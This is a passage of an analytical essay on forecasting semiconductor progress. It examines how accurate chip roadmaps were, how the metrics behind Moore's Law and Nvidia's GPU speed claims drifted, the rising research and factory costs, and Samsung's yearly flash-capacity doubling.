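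| 90 nm (100 in the 1994 roadmap) | none | 2007 | 2004 |
| 65 nm (70 in the 1994 roadmap) | none | 2010 | 2006 |

The 1994 forecast put the 250-nanometre generation one year too late and the 65-nanometre generation four years too late. Nearly all of this error comes from assuming that a new generation would arrive every three years. When one arrives every two years instead, the forecast falls another year behind with each generation.

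Each generation roughly doubles the number of components that fit in a given area. At the 1994 roadmap's pace of one generation every three years, density would have grown about 13-fold from 1995 to 2006. The industry went through five generations in that period, which gives 32-fold growth if we take their names at face value. A forecaster who trusted the roadmap would have underestimated the 2006 density by a factor of about 2.5.

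Chipmakers missed the dates in MicroTech 2000, the 1991 plan, by about a year each time, but by 2001 its error was much smaller than the consensus roadmap's. Three generations are too few to conclude that ambitious plans are usually more accurate than cautious ones. Still, anyone who had dismissed the 1991 plan as a wish would have rejected the more accurate forecast.

The later editions also underestimated the pace. Their planners kept expecting a return to three-year steps, but Intel shipped the first products of a new generation every two years from 2002 to 2014. When the slowdown came, the gap grew well beyond three years. In 2017 Intel expected its next generation no earlier than late 2019, about five years after the previous one.

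Wafer sizes have a more mixed record. In 1994 the planners chose 300-millimetre wafers for the 180- and 130-nanometre generations, which they expected between 2001 and 2004. Intel adopted them with the 130-nanometre generation in about 2002, within the expected period. Wafers of 450 millimetres were supposed to follow with the 22-nanometre generation, but that generation arrived in 2012 without them, and nobody had introduced them by 2020. The shared expectation evidently wasn't enough to make companies adopt a change they no longer thought worthwhile.

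Someone who correctly predicted when each chip generation would arrive could still badly overestimate how fast its processors would run. Until about 2003, smaller transistors had also allowed higher clock rates, meaning more steps each second. Then the chips became too hot to run much faster. Intel's top speed stayed at about 4 billion steps a second for many years, although new generations kept arriving every two years for another decade.

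### How much of the speed-up to credit to the roadmap

The chip industry sped up after it adopted a shared roadmap, but it is hard to establish whether the roadmap's faster target came before or after the speed-up. The roadmaps first dated the two-year cycle from 1995, and editions after 2004 moved that date to 1998. Their tables had three-year steps until the 1997 edition, so the faster target followed the speed-up if 1995 is right and preceded it if 1998 is right.

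Flamm's product dates show why people could disagree. Memory makers usually adopted new generations before anyone else, and his comparison with Intel implies that they reached 350 nanometres in 1994 and 250 nanometres in 1997. The 250-nanometre generation therefore arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap but still three years after the previous one, so the memory makers, at least, may not have accelerated.

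Intel left the memory business in 1985, and its manufacturing then fell behind that of the memory makers, by two years in 1989 and three in 1991. It cut the gap to one year by 1995 and caught up in 1997. Intel therefore started its two-year cycle before the industry had any national roadmap, and the obvious reason is that it had competitors to catch.

This is good evidence that competition can speed up a company without a shared target, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. A company that is behind can buy machines the leaders already use. After 1997 Intel had nobody to follow, and it could keep up a two-year pace only if suppliers also produced new machines every two years. That is when the coordination problem becomes serious and a roadmap is most likely to have helped.

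Competition continued in 1997, however. Flamm points out that Korean companies had become major producers and that Taiwanese ones were growing quickly, so American chipmakers still had strong reason to hurry. Demand for personal computers also surged in the early 1990s, and higher sales could have paid for faster development even without a published schedule.

Lithography may also have improved for reasons other than the roadmap. When SEMATECH's planners met in 1987 and 1988, they considered X-ray machines for the 350-nanometre generation and had no plan to use the existing kind of ultraviolet light. The industry decided only in 1994 that the existing kind would be good enough. Extending a familiar technology is usually easier than introducing a new one, so this may have saved time that no roadmap had included. But lithography isn't fully independent of the roadmap, because its suppliers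 helped write the schedule and then designed their machines to meet it.

Most of the detailed testimony comes from people who were involved. Spencer ran SEMATECH during the years in question. Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies when he was a government official, and later worked for it as a consultant. Both might be expected to give the roadmap generous credit. Flamm thinks the roadmap succeeded in changing the pace, but he also says it's far from clear that it was the only cause. His caution is more convincing because he had a reason to claim more.

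In the later record, seven Intel generations in a row came two years apart, to the nearest year. That regularity fits Brock's view that targets steady a trend. But the pace settled at the two years companies were actually working to, even when the published roadmap had three. If a target steadied the trend, it was probably Intel's own plan, along with its fear of losing its lead, with the shared roadmap helping suppliers keep up.

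We can estimate bounds on the roadmap's effect. Between 1997 and 2014, Intel went through eight generations in 17 years, from 250 nanometres to 14. At three years per generation, it would have completed between five and six. The difference is a little over two doublings, or about five times as many components in the same area. If the industry would otherwise have stayed at three years, the roadmap increased density by at most a factor of five by 2014, and may have had no effect. The upper bound would be higher if, as Brock's argument suggests, an uncoordinated industry would have slowed down further.

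### What prices add

Economists have tried to measure the speed-up using prices adjusted for improvements in the chips. This measure has the advantage of not depending on what companies call a generation. Flamm's figures for DRAM memory chips go back to 1974.

| Period | Average fall in DRAM prices per year |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | 46% |
| 1980–1985 | 43% |
| 1985–1990 | 25% |
| 1990–1995 | 17% |
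| 1995–1999 | 46% |
| 1999–2005 (Korean export prices) | 29% |
| 2005–2011 (Korean export prices) | 38% |

Prices fell far faster in 1995–1999 than in 1990–1995, but they had fallen just as fast before 1985, when generations came every three years and the industry had no shared roadmap. The period from 1985 to 1995 is a poor baseline because trade disputes between the United States, Europe and the Asian memory makers affected prices worldwide. Some of the apparent acceleration was probably a return to normal after the disputes.

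Prices also fell much faster than the new schedule can explain. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same and each generation halves the area of a component, the cost per component also halves. That cost falls by 21 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)) with three years between generations, and by 29 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/2)) with two. After four years, a component that cost a dollar would cost 40 cents on the slower schedule and 25 cents on the faster one. Intel's processor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 62 per cent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, enough to reduce a one-dollar price to about two cents.

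Flamm later estimated how much of the fall in processor prices came from the faster schedule. He attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to better designs and other causes, including any change in profit margins. Of the manufacturing half, he credited between one sixth and one third to the move from three-year to two-year generations, or between 8 and 17 per cent of the total fall. He considers this an underestimate because it leaves out the extra speed of smaller transistors. Even so, most of the sharp fall in prices probably came from causes other than the faster schedule.

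Profit margins are one likely cause. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on processors shrank substantially, which accounts for some of the fall in prices. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that both markups and costs contributed to the price swings, but concluded that the faster fall in costs from the mid-1990s probably reflected a real speed-up in technology. This supports the earlier of the two dates for the change.

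Prices of diodes and similar single devices, the simplest components, rose by 4 per cent a year in 1991–1995, then fell by 9 per cent a year in 1995–1999. Flamm takes the broad fall in prices as a sign that the speed-up reached the whole industry. But a diode gains little from the newest manufacturing process, so it seems more likely that some of the fall came from weaker demand or tougher competition across the whole market. If so, the same forces also lowered the prices of processors and memory chips, and forecasters shouldn't count that effect as technical progress.

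In 2004 Flamm predicted that price falls of more than 60 per cent a year couldn't last, and that the rate for leading-edge chips would settle at a little over 40 per cent. Memory prices then fell more slowly than that, though faster than the 21 per cent a year that the old three-year schedule alone would imply. The prediction is harder to check for processors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official US price index probably became misleading after the early 2000s, when Intel stopped cutting its list prices so much as its chips aged. Flamm's method was to work out how much of the fall the technology could account for and expect the rest to fade, which was still much better than extending the price trend of the late 1990s.

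### Why the shared roadmap closed

Intel and other companies reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012, when, by Flamm's account, its last official edition came out incomplete. The organisers tried a redesigned version, then closed the roadmap in 2016. By then so few companies still made the most advanced chips that a toolmaker could ask its customers directly when they needed new machines. Those customers had little to gain from sharing their dates with each other. The two-year cycle had also ended, so there was no common schedule to organise the work around.

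Its successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the engineers' association IEEE has run since 2016. The working groups start with what phones, data centres and other systems will need, then ask which chips and other devices could provide it. They also study alternatives to the conventional transistor. They still publish tables of expected progress about 15 years ahead, but each leading chipmaker now sets the dates of its next generations in its own plan.

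## Checking that the measured quantity still means the same

Comparing the pace of progress before and after a roadmap works only if the figures for both periods measure the same quantity. Figures for Moore's Law often don't, because people changed the quantity it refers to several times and kept the name. This makes progress look steadier than it was.

### One name, several quantities

Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. At the time, chips did jobs that hand-wired circuits could also do, so they sold only if they were cheap. By 1975 manufacturers were selling memory chips and microprocessors that nobody could have wired by hand. In his new graph, Moore plotted the number of components on the most complex chips on sale, regardless of cost per component.

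| Version | Quantity | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | The cheapest per component each year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components per chip | The most complex on sale |
| Common use, early 1980s | Density | Memory chips (DRAM) |
| Moore, 1995 | Components per chip | DRAMs and processors |
| Business press, 1990s | Performance | Processors |

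Most of these changes were reasonable. A DRAM consists of many identical cells, which makes it easy to design and a good test of how finely a factory can print. Processors have more varied circuits and fewer transistors in the same area, so they fell below the memory curve and dropped out of the record. They returned to the record when they became more important, but were often measured by speed instead of transistor count.

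A processor can get faster without having more transistors. Intel's 486 carried out 20 million instructions a second in 1989, and later versions with the same number of transistors reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991. A plot of transistor counts would therefore have missed a doubling of speed in two years.

Moore's 1975 revision also helped the law's reputation. He announced the slower rate before growth had slowed, so people credited him with foresight when it did. But the slowdown came about five years sooner than he had forecast, which left his figure for 1980 between five and six times too high. Even if growth had matched his predicted rate exactly from then on, his forecast would have stayed too high by the same factor. Popular accounts focus on the growth rate, which he got right.

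"About two years" was also loose enough to fit a wide range of outcomes. People have applied the name Moore's Law to a doubling every 26 months, which gives about 25-fold growth over ten years, and to a doubling every 18 months, the figure in much of the popular press, which gives 102-fold growth.

### Memory chips on one definition

We can avoid the problem by following one quantity on one kind of chip. In an exponential curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubles about every 26 months. The curve explains 76 per cent of the variation.

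The growth rate usually given with this result, 31 per cent a year, matches the 26-month doubling time only if growth compounds continuously, in which case density doubles in ln 2 / 0.31, or a little over 2.2 years. If density instead rose by 31 per cent from one year to the next, doubling would take ln 2 / ln 1.31, or nearly 2.6 years (about 31 months). Doubling every 26 months requires year-on-year growth of 38 per cent. Treating 31 per cent as year-on-year growth would give a forecast of a 15-fold rise over ten years, while the fitted curve gives 25-fold.

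Density also grew more slowly than the capacity of a memory chip, which rose by about 59 per cent a year, the pace of the Japanese memory rule. If density grew by 38 per cent a year, chip area must have grown by about 15 per cent a year, or roughly eightfold over 15 years. A buyer who paid by the square millimetre would have seen much slower progress than 59 per cent a year.

Almost any series that grows a hundredfold will fit an exponential fairly well, so an explained share of 76 per cent does not show that the fit is close. If the 43 chips came out evenly over 15 years and the fit used logarithms, a typical chip would have been about twice or half as dense as the curve implies, a gap of more than two years of progress. Some of that scatter comes from companies that were late with a generation, so it overstates the error in forecasting the best chip. Even so, the trend is much less regular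 than the law's reputation suggests.

### Chips left off the graph

The line in Moore's 1975 graph runs through four points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, with no points for 1965 to 1968. The chips he left out fell short of what the technology allowed, so they would have been below the line. It is uncertain how far below, because precise component counts for the most complex chips of those years are hard to find.

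Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best chip had 64 components in 1965 and 1,024 in 1969. Yearly doubling fits both points exactly and implies 512 components in 1968. If the best chip on sale in 1968 actually had 150, a forecast of 512 would have been more than three times too high, but a graph that left that chip out would not show the error.

Moore reasonably left such chips out because he wanted to show the economic frontier, the most complex chips that manufacturers could make at a low cost per component. In the late 1960s, manufacturing improved faster than designers found uses for it, so a simple chip was poor evidence of what a factory could do.

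There is still a problem with how Moore applied this test. To decide whether a chip came close to the limit, he needed some idea of where the limit was, and the trend line was the obvious guide. He could have avoided this by plotting the most complex chip on sale each year, even if the graph went flat when products lagged. A forecaster who wants to know what customers will be able to buy needs those flat years in the data.

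Moore's qualification soon got lost. In 1977 Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* without adding newer chips, and published a simplified version in *Scientific American*. Moore's label had specified "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's said only "circuit complexity", so readers could easily assume the graph covered chips in general. Other writers widely copied Noyce's graphs, and many people came to believe complexity had grown without interruption for almost 20 years.

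### When nanometres stopped measuring a length

Until the mid-1990s, a process name such as "350 nanometres" roughly matched both the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the distance from one wire to the next. Then engineers began shrinking gates faster than the spacing between wires. At the 130-nanometre generation, gates were about 70 nanometres long. Later, gates shrank much more slowly than the numbers in the names, and Intel's "22-nanometre" transistors had gates of about 26 nanometres.

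The number in each new process name was still about 0.7 times the previous one. This ratio originally had a physical meaning, because shrinking every length in a circuit to 0.7 of its old size roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Eventually manufacturers just chose the next number in the sequence and improved the process however they could. When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, introduced a 16-nanometre process, it kept the wire spacing of its 20-nanometre one. The new process had better transistors, but a forecaster who relied on the names would have expected much denser chips.

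In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". The process was already about as dense as competitors' 7-nanometre processes, so the new name was arguably fairer. But anyone plotting process names would have recorded the renaming as technical progress.

The gap between the nanometre figures in process names and actual chip dimensions is now large. In his lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026), chief scientist of the AI chip designer Nvidia, calls the figures "a little bit made up". Going from 28 nanometres to 4 suggests that lengths shrank sevenfold, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank a little less than threefold. If lengths shrank equally in both directions, the names imply 49 times as many components in the same area, but the wire spacing allows only about nine times as many.

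Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers counting transistors per square millimetre to counting them per chip, because a company can raise the number per chip by making the chip larger or putting several pieces of silicon in one package. He finds that this density now takes more than three years to double.

However, density depends on which circuits someone counts, since some pack more tightly than others. In 2017 Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, proposed a standard formula that gives 60 per cent of the weight to the density of a small logic gate and 40 per cent to that of a larger circuit that stores one bit. By this formula, Intel's 10-nanometre process was about 2.7 times as dense as its 14-nanometre one. The two came about five years apart, so density doubled roughly every three and a half years. Someone who only counted generations would have seen that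 the step came very late, but not that it was larger than usual.

Other proposals use several numbers. The IEEE's roadmap suggested listing gate spacing, wire spacing and the number of transistor layers. In 2020, Philip Wong of Stanford and colleagues proposed listing the densities of logic transistors, of memory and of the connections between the two, because a processor that is waiting for data gains little from extra transistors. These measures are harder to use in advertising, which may be an advantage.

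A better metric can bring back the old problem if people choose it because its trend is smooth. Sun, Narayana and colleagues (2016), in *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications*, divide a computer's capability by the product of its delay, energy use, volume and economic cost. They find that the result doubled every year from 1946 to 2016, while simpler measures drifted off their trends. But they recommend their measure partly because it stayed on trend, so that trend isn't independent evidence that progress was steady. With enough factors to combine, someone can usually find a formula that would have grown smoothly. A real test would check whether the formula keeps growing smoothly for computers built after it was chosen.

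### Splitting Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) do much of the world's AI calculation, and the company says that a single GPU became a thousand times faster at running AI models in ten years. Admirers call this AI version of Moore's Law "Huang's Law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the speeds behind the claim as 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X of 2012 and 4,000 trillion for the H100.

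Dally breaks the gain into factors, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the next chip, the B200. We can add the factors up if we convert each one into doublings (its base-2 logarithm).

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Doublings, K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
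| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon | none | 2× | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 12.2 |

The largest factor comes from using shorter numbers. The K20X did its AI calculations with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit numbers and the B200 can use 4-bit ones. A chip multiplies much as people do by hand, multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Halving the length twice, from 32 bits to 8, gives the factor of 16. According to the table, the step to 4 bits added only another factor of two, although Dally described it as almost four in his lecture.

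This gain can't continue for long at the same rate. Numbers have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would bring them to a single bit. Neural networks also have to stay accurate with less precise numbers. Dally expects further progress from better formats, such as giving each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, and NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) reports that he sees room below today's 4-bit systems. But some of these improvements may only keep answers accurate, without raising the speed figure.

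Gains from complex instructions are nearer their limit. Before a GPU can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiplication and addition uses 1.5, so about 95 per cent of the energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 picojoules for 64 multiplications and 64 additions, plus the same 30 of overhead. The total per multiplication and addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold reduction. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11 per cent, so removing all of it would make them only about 12 per cent more efficient, and Nvidia can't get another 12.5-fold gain this way.

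Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's hardware has been able to skip two of every four numbers in a network if engineers have set those two to zero. This doubles the advertised speed, whether or not a customer's network has zeros in the right places. Dally hopes to skip a larger share of the network's numbers and also zeros in the data, which might yield another doubling or two.

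Better manufacturing is the factor most like the old Moore's Law, and the only one in the table that has repeated generation after generation. But it is slow, since a threefold gain in 12 years is one doubling every seven and a half years. Using two pieces of silicon is easy to repeat if customers will pay for more silicon and power, but it doesn't make the silicon any better. In the Singapore lecture, Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the pair as one GPU. He also gives the B200's gain in energy efficiency over the K20X as 1,250-fold, a quarter of its gain in speed, which implies that it draws about four times as much power.

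### The same chart with the chips of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia has extended its chart several times, and the growth rate has hardly changed. An earlier edition, in slides hosted by the computing society ACM, ended with the A100 and showed a 317-fold gain in eight years. Later editions showed gains of 1,000-fold in 10 years and 5,000-fold in 12 years. All three amount to almost exactly one doubling a year.

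The figures on Dally's chart don't all measure the same thing. Dally labels the vertical axis as 8-bit integer operations, but the first chip's figure is for 32-bit numbers, the H100's includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros, and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. From the H100 to the B200, the headline figure rises fivefold, from 4,000 trillion to 20,000 trillion. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, it rises 2.5-fold in total and only 1.25-fold per piece of silicon.

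Nvidia rates Rubin, its GPU for 2026, at 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Adding Rubin to the chart gives a gain of about 12,700-fold in 14 years, again close to one doubling a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a fivefold gain over the previous generation, comparing the 50 petaflops with 10. But Dally's slides list 20 for that generation's B200, so the 10 is probably a figure without sparsity. If so, the gain is 3.5-fold without sparsity (35 against 10) and 2.5-fold with it (50 against 20).

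Nvidia says that a new feature, adaptive compression, raises Rubin's speed with 4-bit numbers, so the figures with sparsity may rest on different methods for different chips.

The gain is much smaller if we count only 32-bit operations. Rubin does 130 trillion of them a second, 33 times as many as the K20X, which is a doubling about every 2.8 years. This comparison understates Nvidia's progress, because its engineers gave more and more of the chip to shorter numbers once AI developers found they could use them. But a customer whose work needs 32-bit precision, such as some scientific simulation, would see little of the 12,700-fold gain.

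Taken literally, the label on Nvidia's chart would make its newest chip, Rubin, one-eighth as fast as the H100 it sold in 2023. The unit is 8-bit integer operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 250 trillion, while the H100 could do 2,000 trillion without sparsity. Rubin is slower on this measure because Nvidia has moved to other formats.

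The meaning of "one GPU" has also changed. TechSpot described a 3.6-exaflop Rubin cabinet called the NVL144. Nvidia now sells a cabinet of the same speed under the name NVL72. Each Rubin package contains two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia evidently switched from counting pieces to counting packages. The cabinet's 3,600 petaflops work out to 25 per GPU under the old count and 50 under the new one. A forecaster who took the first figure from an old article and the second from Nvidia's current specifications would wrongly conclude that speed per GPU had doubled.

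### Goodhart's law for chips

Goodhart's law predicts roughly this kind of drift. If customers and investors judge a chip by its peak operations per second, a company will look for the easiest way to raise that figure. Using lower-precision numbers, skipping zeros and adding a second die all raise it quickly. Process names drifted in a similar way once customers started treating a smaller number as a better process.

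However, the evidence doesn't show that Nvidia's engineers used the thousandfold figure as a target; it was a count of past progress. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt quotes Dally as saying that the growth of AI models set the pace, because Nvidia felt it had to meet the demand. Shorter numbers are also a real improvement for anyone whose model works just as well with them, which seems to include most AI developers. Goodhart's law is a reason here not to treat each doubling of the peak figure as equally useful and equally easy to repeat.

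The time taken to complete a fixed task is harder to game than a peak speed. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, times how long computers take to train particular neural networks to a set accuracy. By Dally's figures, the best result on the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the first results on the A100, two and a half years earlier, while the peak speed on the chart had risen only 3.2-fold. Much of the difference came from software, which by itself made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. So the peak figure can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. It also misses some hardware improvements. For example, Nvidia's 2025 chip, Blackwell Ultra, doubled the speed of calculating exponentials, which can slow down language models.

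### AMD's published formulas

By contrast, Nvidia's competitor AMD sets efficiency goals that state the formula, starting year and end date in advance. In 2014 it aimed to make its notebook processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020, and it reported a 31.7-fold gain. In 2021 it promised a 30-fold gain between 2020 and 2025 for servers that do AI training and scientific computing, and it reported a 38-fold gain. Its current goal is a 20-fold gain between 2024 and 2030 for a whole cabinet of AI hardware. All these results are self-reported.

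| AMD goal | Period | Promised | Implied doubling time | Reported by AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook processors | 2014–2020 | 25× | 16 months | 31.7× |
| AI and scientific servers | 2020–2025 | 30× | 12 months | 38× |
| AI cabinets | 2024–2030 | 20× | 17 months | Still running |

This approach is useful because outsiders could have seen AMD miss its 2025 goal. Someone would have noticed if the company had met it by switching to peak speed or choosing a more flattering starting year. Outsiders can also see that AMD is promising slower progress to 2030 than it reported to 2025.

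Even a published formula can reward improvements other than the one a forecaster cares about. For notebooks, AMD divided performance on standard tests by typical energy use as defined by the US Energy Star programme, which covers the power a notebook draws when it is off, asleep or idle. AMD could therefore raise the ratio substantially by cutting idle power. That is useful to someone running a notebook on battery, but the 31.7-fold figure doesn't mean that a hard calculation took one thirty-second of the energy.

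The server formula divided calculating speed by the power of a whole server, with four accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) and their host processor. It specified 64-bit numbers for scientific work, but for AI it gave 16-bit formats only as examples, which left some room for shorter ones. The 2030 goal is explicitly based on the assumption that AI developers will keep moving to shorter numbers. This makes it a less consistent measure over time, but a forecaster can remove the effect of that assumption.

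### Checks before fitting a line

- Write down the unit, the number format and the meaning of "one chip" for the first and last points. If they differ, recompute the series on one definition, even if that leaves fewer points.
- Look for missing years, and find out whether someone left them out because the products were disappointing.
- Replace process names with measured spacings or densities.
- Check whether a yearly growth rate is continuous or compounds once a year.
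- Split the total gain into factors, convert them to doublings, and ask of each one how many more times it could happen.
- Compare peak speed with the time or energy needed for a fixed task.
- Find out whether the company chose the metric before or after it knew the result.

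## Counting the cost of staying on target, and recognising the end

Even when we measure a trend the same way throughout, the extra spending that keeps it on target can hide the fact that progress is getting harder. Forecasters therefore need a record of what the progress cost and some idea of what companies do shortly before they give up on the target.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

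In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much research effort it takes to sustain Moore's Law. They treat yearly growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one adds, which they call research productivity. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must fall by the same factor.

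"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it uses patents to estimate what share of the research concerned semiconductors. It then divides each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. If that average is $50,000, research spending of $100 million counts as 2,000 researchers, whether the money goes on salaries or machines.

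By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. The paper assumes that the number of transistors on a processor doubled every two years over the same period, which is growth of 35 per cent a year compounded continuously. It takes that steady rate from a well-known chart rather than estimating it year by year. If growth had already slowed by 2014, research productivity fell even further than the paper calculated.

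The multiple depends on which companies and which spending they count.

| What they counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× |
| Only the share of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors | 8× |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory firms at half weight | 11× |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory firms at half weight | 26× |
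| Intel alone | 347× |
| Intel and AMD | 352× |

The two largest figures are weak evidence about Moore's Law. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so its 347-fold rise mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. The other estimates imply that effort had to double roughly every nine to 14 years.

We can use these figures to estimate what would happen if spending stopped growing. Suppose research gets harder as density rises, so that the growth rate is g = αS / A^β, where S is effort, A is density, and α and β are constants. If g stays at 35 per cent a year while effort grows by 6.8 per cent a year, β must be about 0.19 (0.068 / 0.35). If effort then stays fixed, the growth rate after t years is 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t). After ten years, the doubling time has risen from two years to about 3.4, and density has risen 14-fold instead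 of 32-fold.

Showing that the target caused the extra spending is harder. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling as a goal, but chip sales were growing too, and a growing business usually spends more on research whatever its targets are. They also suggest that the huge expansion of chip research may itself be part of the reason research productivity fell so fast, because it used up the easier improvements sooner.

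### Objections to the figure

Guzey, Rischel and three co-authors object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. They suppose that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. The number of transistors engineers added to a chip each year grew more than a millionfold from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so by this measure each researcher became 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that nobody should be surprised if doubling density from 32 million to 64 million times its original level takes more people than the first doubling did.

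This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. But Moore's Law is a forecast of exponential growth, so their definition is the right one for a forecaster, who needs to know how much research effort the next doubling will take.

Guzey and colleagues also show that four adjustments, none of them absurd, could turn the 18-fold increase into a halving. For example, they divide the increase by four because a larger workforce will include less talented people, and by two because the companies have become older and slower. But they think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors reply by asking whether anyone believes that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's Law in 1975 and 2005.

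I'd leave most of these adjustments out of a forecast, because a company that has to hire weaker engineers to stay on schedule still has to pay them. The exception is the adjustment for the age of the companies. If research looks harder only because Intel became slow as it aged, a younger rival could continue the trend for less money.

Much of the later spending was Intel's, so the blog Nintil tested whether the rising cost was Intel's alone by counting only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the toolmakers. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after adjusting for wages. The adjusted figure doubled every six or seven years, faster than in the main estimate. Part of the rise must come from TSMC growing from a small company into a leading one, but the result doesn't suggest that the rising cost was limited to Intel.

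Some of the effort was also duplicated, since rivals paid separate teams to solve the same problems. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme correction that halves the growth rate of effort. Effort would then still have risen about fourfold (the square root of 18) instead of 18-fold.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* cites work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that American firms get at least as many patents per research dollar as they did in 1977. The article concludes that the problem is markets that fail to reward good inventions. That may well be true of the economy as a whole, but it fits chips less well, because chipmakers did get their inventions to market and patent counts don't measure doublings.

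### Factories and the firms that can afford them

The cost includes factories as well as research. Yeung, Huang and Xing's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* puts the cost of an advanced chip factory at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s. That is a hundredfold rise in roughly 40 years, or 12 per cent a year, some of it ordinary inflation. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports a similar estimate by Thompson and Spanuth of 11 per cent a year over 25 years.

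Components can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If density doubles every two years, each square centimetre of silicon carries 41 per cent more components each year, which easily outweighs a 12 per cent annual rise in the cost of the factory. The problem is the size of the market, because a company has to spend the $20 billion before it sells anything and must then sell an enormous number of chips to earn it back.

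Yeung and colleagues put worldwide chip sales at $485 billion in 2018 and $570 billion in 2022, growth of about 4 per cent a year. If the cost of a factory rises by 12 per cent a year and the sales needed to support it rise in proportion, the number of leading factories the market can support falls by about 7 per cent a year, halving in a little under ten years. This calculation is crude, and AI spending has since raised demand, but it shows why companies kept dropping out of leading-edge chipmaking even in years when sales were growing.

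Semiconductor Digest reported that an Intel manager described the same pressure at an industry conference around 2011. He said a factory cost about $4 billion, a pilot line another $1 billion to $2 billion, and a team to develop the process $500 million to $1 billion. He said only a company with a large market and good profit margins could support these costs.

*Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips* counts more than 20 leading-edge manufacturers in 2001 and two about 20 years later. *The Globalized Industry*, an unsigned history, counts three in 2020: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The two sources presumably differ on whether Intel was still at the leading edge.

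The loss of competitors makes the industry's trend more fragile, because the trend depends on whichever company does best. Suppose each company has an even chance of delivering its next process on time, independently of the others. With 20 companies, the chance that all of them are late is about one in a million. With three it is one in eight, and with two, one in four. Real chipmakers buy the same machines and face the same physics, so their delays aren't independent, and the chance of all 20 being late was always higher than one in a million. Still, TSMC made well over 85 per cent of the most advanced chips in 2022, by Yeung and colleagues' figures, so the trend at the leading edge now depends heavily on one company's schedule.

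### Samsung's yearly doubling

Flash memory keeps its data when the power is off, which is why phones and cameras use it. Hwang Chang-gyu, who ran Samsung's semiconductor business, claimed that the capacity of a flash chip would double every year. Kim's *Samsung Unveils World's First 64-Gigabit Flash Memory Chip* dates the claim to 2002, but Samsung's own announcement, *Industry's First 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2004), traces it to a 2001 conference.

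The capacity of Samsung's chips doubled eight times in eight years, from 256 megabits in 1999 to 8 gigabits in 2004 and 64 gigabits in October 2007. Kim reported that Samsung had proven "Hwang's Law" for the eighth year running. Hwang's position allowed him to order his engineers to meet the forecast, although the announcements don't show what he told them.

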